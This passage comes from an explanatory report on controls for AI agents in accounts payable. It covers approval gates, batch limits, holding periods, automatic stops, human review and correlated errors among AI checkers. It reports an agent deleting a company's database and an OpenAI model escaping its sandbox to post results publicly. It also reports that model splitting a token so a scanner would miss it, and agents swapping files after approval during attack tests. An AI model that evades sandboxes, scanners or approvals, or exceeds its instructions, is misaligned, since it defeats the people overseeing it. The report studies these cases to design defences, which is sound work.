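Nearly a third of the attacks still worked after the roles were separated, and the sandbox stopped most of those. A payables department should expect a similar result, so an approval step in the accounting system needs a hard limit behind it, such as one at the bank, that holds even if the agent gets around the step.

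The main drawback was that the controls refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks. All six refusals happened because the gate permitted work in folders that the sandbox blocked. A company would have the same problem if its accounting system let managers approve payments of up to $5,000 while its bank refused anything over $3,000. Careful setup could prevent many of these refusals. The gate was cheap to run because it makes no calls to a language model, whereas the three models cost an average of $0.22 for each attempted decision. Keeping a reliable log added more overhead than the gate. When eight processes wrote to the log at once, 31% of the entries vanished, and the lock that fixed this made each entry take about 4.5 times as long.

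Approvals had to be tied to exact contents. Jing's first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the new one. In a live trial, two of seven swapped versions deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. A later version allowed an agent to reuse an old approval. Jing found both faults, and two others, by running attacks. Design review had caught none of the four.

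The figures need some caution. Jing, a lone independent researcher, built both the system and the test on a single Windows computer. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. In a trial with the real sandbox, a similar share of commands took effect (5 of 66), but they were not the five the simulation had predicted. The study also leaves out collusion between agents, so it doesn't show whether one agent can safely approve another's actions.

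A further limit for payables is that the system blocks only actions an agent has no authority to take. If an agent misreads a tax rule, this kind of control would let all the resulting entries through, because the agent is authorized to post them.

### In place of job rotation and leave

Many companies rotate staff between jobs and require people in sensitive posts to take leave. Frauds that need daily attention and honest misunderstandings both tend to surface when somebody else does the work. An agent takes no leave, so its misreading of a rule can continue until someone changes the configuration.

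The company can have other people redo a sample of the agent's work. Once a month, two clerks might spend a day processing 100 of the agent's invoices from the original documents, without seeing its entries, and then compare the results. If the agent has misread a rule that affects one invoice in ten, about 10 of the 100 should differ (the figures are illustrative). A different AI system could reprocess far more invoices for less money, though it may misread the same rule. Using clerks also keeps people in practice at the work, which the company will need if it ever has to stop the agent.

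Rotation and leave still make sense for the people who work with the agent, because whoever writes its instructions can now affect every invoice in the department. All of this reasoning is by analogy with human staff, so if several months of repeating the work reveal no problems, the company could reasonably repeat it less often.

### How speed multiplies an error

For an error within the agent's authority, the damage depends on how much work goes out before someone stops it:

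wrong items released = items per hour × share affected × hours until stopped

An item counts as released once it leaves the agent for the ledger or for payment. In the payables example, suppose a rule applies to 10% of invoices. A clerk who misreads the rule and processes 6.25 invoices an hour gets 6.25 × 0.10 × 40 = 25 invoices wrong in a five-day, 40-hour week. An agent that misreads it the same way and processes the whole month's 10,000 invoices in an hour gets 10,000 × 0.10 × 1 = 1,000 wrong.

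A batch limit reduces losses more than slowing the agent down does. If the agent worked at the pace of all ten clerks, 500 invoices a day, and somebody checked at the end of the week, it would still release 250 wrong ones. With a batch limit, the agent releases 200 invoices and can't start on the next 200 until a check has passed. If the check detects the fault, the loss is about 200 × 0.10 = 20 wrong invoices, however fast the agent works.

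Smaller batches reduce the loss further but need more checks. The figures below are based on the assumptions that each check takes a person 15 minutes, whatever the batch size, and that the first check finds the fault.

| Batch size (illustrative) | Wrong invoices released | Checks a month | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 200 | 50 |
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
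| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

Checks sometimes miss faults. If each check independently has a 50% chance of finding the fault, finding it takes two batches on average and the loss doubles to about 40 wrong invoices. If the checker misreads the rule in the same way as the agent, the batches give no protection and all 1,000 wrong invoices go out. Rare errors are also hard to catch, because a rule that affects one invoice in 200 puts only one wrong entry in each batch. A department could use batches of 50 for the first week after any change to the agent and larger ones once the results look steady. It could also hold each batch until it passes the check. This would stop any batch with a detected fault from going out, but it would delay the correct invoices too.

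### Knight Capital and limits that stopped nothing

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a fault in ordinary, non-AI software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market, and missed the eighth. On 1 August that server began running old code that no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average loss of roughly $10 million a minute.

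Knight had limits and warnings, but they weren't connected to anything that could stop an order. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but trading continued far beyond it. Senior staff could see the holdings grow on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

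Nobody had clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians searched for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault. An instruction to disconnect first and diagnose later would have made "hours until stopped" much smaller.

The SEC emphasizes that Knight could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones at the last point before orders left the firm. A close equivalent in accounts payable is a fixed rule in the payment system that blocks any payment in excess of the invoices managers have approved, whatever caused the error.

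### Caps, holding periods and reversible actions

Suppose the department later lets the agent pay existing suppliers up to $500 without a person's approval. That cap prevents a single $50,000 mistake, but not a $15 tax error repeated on 1,000 invoices, which costs $15,000. An agent could also avoid the cap by splitting a $1,500 bill into three payments. The department therefore also needs a limit on the total for each supplier and each day. That total should include payments waiting to go out. Knight's limits for its trading groups did not count orders it had sent but not yet completed. Any cap also sends some correct payments to a person for approval, so a low cap takes up part of the time the agent saved.

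A holding period puts a delay between a decision and its effect, so that somebody can cancel it. Railway already had one when PocketOS lost its database. Customers who deleted data through the provider's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface, which software uses, deleted data at once. Another customer had lost data on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee confirmed that the recovery window covered only deletions made through the website. The safeguard therefore covered people, who work slowly, but not the programs that could do the most damage in a few seconds. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to its programming interface. PocketOS got its data back after about 30 hours of disruption, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

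Holding periods also cause problems. In another support thread, *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user could not restart a service because the deleted data still took up the space, and could not shorten the 48-hour wait. A two-day hold on an invoice due in 30 days does little harm, but it can make a company miss an early-payment discount or annoy a supplier who needs the money, so staff need a way to release urgent payments sooner. The hold is also useful only if someone checks the waiting payments.

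Some actions are easier to reverse than others. An accountant can cancel a wrong ledger entry with a correcting one, but money sent to a fraudster's account may never come back, and nobody can unsend an email to a supplier. In an interview with IT-Online, Alex Levine, an analyst at the research company Gartner, advises finance chiefs to start with a contained, low-risk process in which errors are visible and reversible. For payables, that means letting an agent code invoices long before letting it release payments. Even reversible errors can take work to fix. To correct 1,000 wrong tax entries, staff must first find them, and some may already have gone into a tax return.

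### Automatic stops

An automatic stop suspends the agent when a measurement goes outside its usual range. In payables, the trigger could be a sudden change in the share of invoices with a given tax code, a jump in rejected entries, or two payments for the same amount to one supplier. The stop has to work from outside the agent, by disabling its account and freezing its queued work.

False alarms are the obvious drawback. If a stop has a 2% chance of triggering wrongly on each of the month's 50 batches, the department can expect about one false stop a month. A less sensitive trigger would interrupt less work but let more errors through before it acted. A real stop is more disruptive because each day without the agent leaves 500 invoices unprocessed, and if only three of the ten clerks remain, they need more than three days to clear that backlog. A manager facing it will be tempted to switch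 the agent back on before anyone has found the cause, which is a good reason to decide in advance who may restart it.

Controls that check each action separately can fail with agents that work for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model in limited internal use at the company. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise, it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to the website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

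In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Splitting a bill to stay under a payment cap would work the same way, because a control that checks each step separately can approve every one.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that tracks the entire run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

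This is a company's account of its own product, and it includes no catch rate or count of false alarms. OpenAI says it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, which is a short time to judge by. It also says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning them to cut unnecessary interruptions. The pause also could not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

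A payables department can restart its agent in a similar order. It disables the agent's account, finds the cause, and uses the test copy of the accounting system to run the corrected agent on the invoices that went wrong. If the results are right, the agent returns to live work in batches of 50.

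## Designing human review of agents' work

Catching an agent's misreading of a tax rule depends on how well people review its work and how much of it they have time to review, because batch limits and permissions can't catch the error by themselves.

### What makes a management review effective

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its inspectors examined 309 audits that covered internal control and found that in 46 of them the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on the controls. They often reported poor testing of management reviews. PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013) explains that a sign-off by itself, or the fact that nobody has found an error, is almost no evidence that a review works.

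PCAOB gives the example of a company with four branches. Each month, the controller of each branch compares its expenses with last year's figures and with the forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a threshold that the chief financial officer has set, and the two of them decide whether the accounts need correcting. To test this review, an auditor repeats the comparison on the same data and checks whether the controller found the same differences and resolved them. Whether the review would catch a serious error depends on several features:

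- The threshold for follow-up has to be well below the size of error that would matter.
- The comparison has to be detailed enough. Revenue by product line reveals more than total revenue.
- The underlying data have to be complete and accurate.
- The reviewer needs the competence to recognise a problem and the authority to act on it. Jarmak calls a review advisory if the work can still go ahead after the reviewer has rejected it.
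- The record has to show what the reviewer questioned, what the answer was and what changed as a result.

The payables department shows why the threshold and the level of detail matter. Suppose a manager investigates any account that differs from its budget by more than $25,000. If an agent makes a $15 tax error on each of 1,000 invoices, the total error is $15,000, so the manager never looks into it. If she compared the tax on delivery charges with its budget separately, using a threshold of $2,000, she would see the error in the first month.

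Several of these features weaken when an agent does the work. Managers often use last year's figures as the expected ones. Once the agent has coded a full year of invoices, a mistake it has made since the first day appears in both sets of figures, so the comparison shows no difference. If the agent also prepares the report or drafts the explanations, the manager is checking the agent's work against the agent's own work. The report should therefore come straight from the ledger, and a person should investigate any differences. Competence can also decline, though more slowly, because a company with fewer clerks has fewer people who know how to code an unusual invoice.

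Fluent output also removes clues that an entry may be wrong. An unsure clerk may leave a query or a half-finished entry, whereas an agent's wrong entry can look as complete as its correct ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a similar argument about research by AI agents. Training on human feedback favours output that looks right to people, and reviewers may struggle to identify agents' mistakes because they are unlike human ones. A large volume of work also pressures reviewers to be quick.

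### How well people catch errors in AI output

*EduPanel* (2026) directly tested how well people check AI output, using a system that rates teaching videos. Experts said how far they agreed with each of the system's ratings, some of which contained errors that the researchers had planted. The experts gave a planted error a lower agreement score than a correct rating 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, they detected only 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest in the test.

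People miss many errors in each other's work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 203 peer reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A company that replaces clerks with an agent may therefore already have weak review, and that weakness matters more once many errors share a cause.

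The clearest example of over-reliance on AI is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose results Lijo (2026) compares with other published findings in *Counting the Bandages*. The researchers gave business consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4, then a leading model, handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. A third group, who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. Lijo also points out that the consultants may have had little reason to check carefully in an experiment, rather than too much trust in the model.

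Other results are more encouraging. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants were about 25% faster and their work scored at least 30% higher for quality. In a trial with physicians, those who used GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher on reasoning. Human checks were also associated with much higher accuracy in the MADP study of document processing. Accounting Today's *Humans* describes a medical organisation whose AI purchasing system confused 20 boxes of gloves with 20 cases. A manual review caught the mistake before it became expensive. Someone who knows how many gloves the organisation uses can spot that error quickly, whereas a plausible but wrong account code is much harder to notice.

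A reviewer who usually finds nothing wrong may also become worse at spotting the rare errors. Lijo cites a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which found that people often miss rare items in visual searches. Checking invoices is a different task, but the finding is a reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. None of these experiments followed reviewers through a long shift, so they don't show how quickly fatigue sets in.

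Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training checked 40 data analyses for major errors, with three reviewers per analysis. They did not know that AI agents had written the analyses. Their agreement was only 0.30 on AC1, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The outcome of a doubtful case can therefore depend heavily on who reviews it.

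### When output outgrows the reviewers

Careful reviewers still need enough time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double finished code changes per engineer within a year. After ten months, the company had nearly reached the target and was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. Only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

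The company kept up mainly by moving review from people to software.

| Share of code changes that received | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some changes need no comment, so a silent approval isn't necessarily careless, but it leaves the same kind of record as a bare signature, which the PCAOB treats as almost no evidence of review.

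The share of changes that developers later had to reverse fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers still examined AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval than the same developers' other work. These short-term measures of quality miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, according to He and colleagues. The company also had unusually generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see different results.

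Human review is also incomplete elsewhere, though not always because of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it partly reflected who made the changes. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before agents came into use. In a McKinsey survey of ordinary business use, reported by Accounting Today, only 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees review all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees check 20% of it or less.

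An agent in payables reduces the number of people who look closely at each invoice, without increasing the number of invoices. As an illustration, suppose that three of the ten clerks stay on as reviewers and that a careful check takes five minutes. Checking all 500 of a day's invoices would take almost 42 hours, the full working time of more than five people. If each of the three clerks reviews for four hours a day, they can check 144 invoices, or 29%. The budget holders still approve every invoice, but a manager who knows that payables has already checked the coding may approve it out of habit.

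### How much checking is worth the time

Lijo, an independent researcher, offers a simple model of how long a person should spend checking a piece of AI work. It uses three quantities, all in minutes. A reviewer needs an average of κ to find an error that is present. Repairing an error the reviewer finds takes R, and dealing later with one that escapes takes c.

Suppose the agent's work contains an error with probability q. In the first minute of checking, the reviewer has a chance of roughly 1/κ of finding an error if there is one, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The expected saving from that minute is q(c − R)/κ, so it is worth spending only if this is more than one minute. Checking therefore pays only if q is above

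break-even error rate = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, dealing with one that escapes takes 600 minutes, and repairing one takes 10 minutes. The break-even rate is then 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

If the agent's error rate, q, is above the break-even rate, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance of an uncaught error falls to the break-even rate. Under the model's assumption that the chance of a given error going unnoticed falls exponentially with time, as e^(−V/κ) after V minutes, this takes κ × ln(q / break-even rate) minutes. The table applies this formula to the same example.

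| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, a better agent saves time but doesn't reduce escaped errors, because the reviewer checks less as the agent improves. Escapes fall only once the agent is so accurate that checking stops. Before then, a company can reduce escapes by making errors quicker to find. If finding an error took 2.5 minutes instead of 5, the break-even rate would halve to about 0.42%, and the share of errors that escape would also halve.

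The break-even rate also varies with the kind of error. The illustrative error profile put the cost of a wrong account at $20 and of a double payment at $900. At $40 an hour, those costs equal 30 and 1,350 minutes of staff time. If either error takes 2 minutes to look for and 5 to repair, the break-even rate is 2 / 25, or 8%, for a wrong account and 2 / 1,345, or about 0.15%, for a double payment. The agent in that profile chose a wrong account on 1.5% of invoices and paid twice on 0.2%. On these figures, it is worth having a person look for double payments but not for wrong accounts.

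This calculation treats each invoice separately, so it leaves out errors that share a cause. A reviewer who finds one wrong account may discover that the agent misread a rule that affects 1,000 invoices, which makes the check worth far more than $20. A department should still check for some low-cost errors, particularly after a change to the agent.

The model rests on five assumptions:

- Each piece of work has at most one error that matters.
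- The chance of missing an error falls exponentially with checking time.
- Repairs introduce no new errors.
- The reviewer knows the agent's error rate and takes the full cost of an escape into account.
- The reviewer decides in advance how long to check and keeps going even after finding an error.

The constant escape rate depends on these details. If the reviewer stops at the first error, escapes are 0.84% when the agent errs on 2% of items and 0.60% when it errs on 30%, so slightly more errors escape when the agent is better. With other patterns of detection, the escape rate also changes as the agent improves. Nobody has yet tested the prediction of a constant escape rate on people. The assumption about costs also looks doubtful in many offices, because the person who approves an invoice seldom has to sort out the tax return.

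Whatever the pattern of detection, a reviewer who underestimates an agent's error rate spends no more time checking than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many errors. In the main example, a reviewer who believes that the agent errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes on each item but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, assuming that the agent is worse than it looks wastes less time.

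### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model, but the reviewers were AI systems, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers. An AI model reviewed short briefs containing nine financial figures for three companies. In some briefs, Lijo had deliberately made one figure wrong. The reviewer could look up figures in the companies' filings one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes and save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

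When the reviewer received the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked everything or nothing. The model had predicted a gradual increase. In another trial, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. No wrong figures got through when the instructions gave the true rate. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but, using the stated time penalties, added 135 minutes per brief later.

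Every error the reviewer missed was in a figure it hadn't looked up. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment used one reviewing model, with its costs written into its instructions, and could detect only large effects. If people behave similarly, showing a reassuring accuracy figure on the review screen could do more harm than showing none.

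### Choosing which items a person sees

When reviewers don't have time to check every item carefully, they can check all of them quickly or a few carefully. The three clerks in the example have 720 minutes a day, or 86 seconds for each of the 500 invoices. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, Lijo's exponential curve gives a 25% chance of catching one in that time. A five-minute check has a 63% chance, but the clerks can do only 144 of those a day. If they choose the 144 at random, they catch 18% of all errors. Careful checks catch more errors than quick ones only if the selected invoices contain at least 40% of the errors. These figures are illustrative and ignore the time it takes to open each document, which would take up a larger share of a quick check, but they show that selective review depends on choosing invoices that are likely to contain errors.

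Four signs can help with the selection:

- Value matters because a wrong payment of $50,000 does more damage than one of $50.
- Reversibility matters because payments are harder to undo than ledger entries.
- Novelty covers new suppliers, unfamiliar invoice layouts, and rules or agent settings that have just changed.
- The agent's confidence can help if the company has tested whether the agent really makes more errors when its stated confidence is low. Reid and colleagues warn that language models frequently misstate their confidence.

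In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI measured the value of a useful confidence signal. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 medical audit cases, such as checking whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. They accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and assumed that a clinician would review the rest. They chose each agent's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

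GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases, and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, to show that agent and reviewer together would get at least 76% of cases right. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so no threshold could divide its cases finely enough, and it met the target only when a person reviewed every case.

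These results depend on an assumption about the reviewers. No clinician reviewed the cases in the study, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. Overall accuracy follows from a simple formula:

overall accuracy = share accepted × agent's accuracy on those + share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy

With 90% accurate reviewers, the estimates are 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. Both are well above the 76% target because the researchers required a safety margin and statistical confidence. If reviewers were only 70% accurate, the same formula would give about 80% for Sonnet 5 and 75% for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 would miss the target. Reviewers could be this inaccurate because the cases on which an agent has low confidence may also be hard for people. A company should measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases they will receive.

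Reviewers who check only the cases that a system flags will also miss the errors it fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by reviewing ordinary cases as well. Reviewing ordinary cases still helped when the AI flagged every error it could detect, raising the number from 21 to 27, because there were some kinds of error it could not detect. The results depend on assumed detection rates, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that is confidently wrong about a tax rule.

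The payables department could divide its 144 daily checks as follows, counting each invoice only under the first reason that applies.

| Reason for review (illustrative) | Invoices a day |
|---|---|
| Amount above $10,000 | 15 |
| New supplier or changed bank details | 10 |
| New invoice layout, or a rule or setting that has just changed | 35 |
| Confidence below the tested threshold | 60 |
| Random choice from the remainder | 24 |

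The randomly selected invoices show how many errors the other selection criteria miss. If they contain almost as many errors per invoice as the low-confidence group, the confidence signal does little to help find errors, and the department should reassign the checks it spends on that group.

### Keeping reviewers effective

Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an analysis of randomised trials in which measures aimed at peer reviewers improved the quality of their reviews by only 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. Changing how much work reviewers are given and how it is presented to them looks more promising, although evidence for the particular changes is still limited.

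The first change is a limit on workload. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and to decide in advance which work can go ahead without a person. In payables, the limit might be four hours of review a day for each clerk, or 48 invoices at five minutes each. When the queue exceeds the limit, the department should hold the agent's next batch or bring in another reviewer. Otherwise, the clerks will probably spend less time on each invoice. A fixed limit does delay some payments. Four hours is only a starting guess, and the department can adjust it by comparing catch rates early and late in a session.

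The department can measure catch rates by seeding errors, which means placing known errors in the work. Suppose it adds five a day, or 100 a month, and the clerks catch 60. Their catch rate is about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points. If they also find 45 real errors in the invoices they review that month, those invoices probably contained about 75, of which about 30 got through. Seeding may also give reviewers a reason to keep looking, because they come across errors more often.

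The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble the agent's real ones. The experts in *EduPanel* caught large errors almost twice as often as small ones, so a department that seeds only absurd amounts will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It should copy real mistakes from the agent's error profile, including plausible wrong accounts. It also needs a list of the seeded invoices, kept hidden from reviewers, and a block in the payment system that stops any of those invoices from being posted or paid. Staff should know that the department seeds errors. With about 33 seeded errors per clerk each month, the results are too uncertain to rank individuals, and using them for discipline would encourage clerks to flag everything.

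Reviewers also work faster when the evidence is beside each claim. For the 38-chair invoice, the screen could show the agent's figure of $4,560 next to the matching lines of the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record. In Lijo's model, finding errors faster reduces both escapes and total cost, though he hasn't tested that prediction on people. Software should copy the evidence directly from the original documents, because an agent that summarizes them can repeat its own misreading convincingly. Reviewers also need a quick way to open the full document, because the decisive detail may be on a page that the agent ignored.

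For entries that require judgment, the clerk reviewing them can answer before seeing the agent's answer. The screen hides the agent's account and tax code until she has chosen her own, then shows both, and she explains any difference. This prevents the agent's answer from influencing hers, and her explanations record what she questioned. It takes longer than approving a suggestion, so the department might reserve it for the 24 random invoices and those affected by a new rule.

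The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the agent's answer is indirect. Experts in *EduPanel* who had already made their own ratings revised only 21% of them after seeing a planted error, so they mostly resisted the wrong answer. But they revised only 17% after seeing a correct answer, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds at all. A department can test this itself by hiding the agent's answer on half of the seeded invoices. After two months it would have about 100 invoices in each group, enough to detect a difference in catch rates of roughly 14 percentage points or more.

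## Using rules and other AI systems as checkers

The three remaining clerks can carefully check only 144 of the day's 500 invoices. Software can check all 500, using either fixed rules or a second AI system. But a new checker adds protection only if it catches errors that the existing checks miss, so the department needs to know how often the checkers miss the same errors.

### The chance that two checkers miss the same error

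Suppose the agent gets 200 invoices wrong in a month and two checkers each miss 10% of errors. One checker alone lets 20 errors through. If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10% of those 20, so only 2 get through. If the two always miss the same errors, the second catches none of the 20.

Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. If each misses a share p of errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

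chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both checkers miss an error if their misses are unrelated, and the second is what the correlation adds. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, both checkers miss the same 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of errors, or 11 of the 200. If the checkers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the chance is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This formula doesn't explain why misses overlap. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow an explanation from reliability engineering, where engineers estimate how often a component and its backup fail together. They apply it to an agent and the system that audits it, but the arithmetic is the same for two checkers. In this common-cause model, a shared cause makes both checkers miss an error with probability c. Otherwise, each misses it independently with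 probability q. So

each checker's miss rate, p = c + (1 − c)q

chance that both miss = c + (1 − c)q²

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and 90% of each checker's misses have a shared cause. Both checkers then miss 9% of all errors because of the shared cause. Each independently misses 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%, of the remaining errors. Together, they miss 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 9% of all errors.

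| Share of misses with a shared cause (illustrative, p = 10%) | Correlation, ρ | Both miss | Errors that get through, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 46% | 0.43 | 4.9% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 9.0% | 18 |
| 100% | 1 | 10.0% | 20 |

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90% figure, which nobody has measured, to represent a checker built on the same model as the agent. They derived the 46% figure from a real panel of nine AI models and use it for a checker from a different vendor. The 5% figure comes from an engineering standard for electronic equipment of varied design, and they assume that combining models from different vendors with a fixed rule could match it.

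In the common-cause model, adding checkers of the same kind hardly helps. However many there are, they all miss the 9% of errors that have the shared cause, whereas two unrelated checkers would miss only 1%. But Ghanem and Al-Bander accept an objection from another researcher, Toeda, that the correlation between pairs of checkers can't establish such a minimum, because some errors may just be harder to spot than others. A model based on difficulty alone gives the same results for pairs as the common-cause model, but different results for larger groups. If misses are as correlated as in the nine-model panel, the common-cause model predicts that nine checkers would all miss 4.6% of errors, while the difficulty model predicts 0.9%. A company that wants a third AI checker therefore has to test all three on the same errors.

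Difficult cases can make even unrelated systems fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

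Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than their accuracy would predict. When they asked nine models to judge other models' answers, all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta to be 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. A checker that resembles the agent may therefore be too ready to approve its work.

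Those studies used models that are now old, but two studies from 2026 found similar overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Using the design effect, Kohli calculated that the nine models carried as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

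In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two replies to a prompt. Their main panel had five small models that anyone can download, each run with two different prompts. They also tested leading commercial models.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families, three datasets | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
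| Kohli: people on the same datasets (estimate) | 10 | not given | 4.0–5.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the pooled answers to each question, so the figures for people are only rough evidence that people's errors overlap less than models' do.

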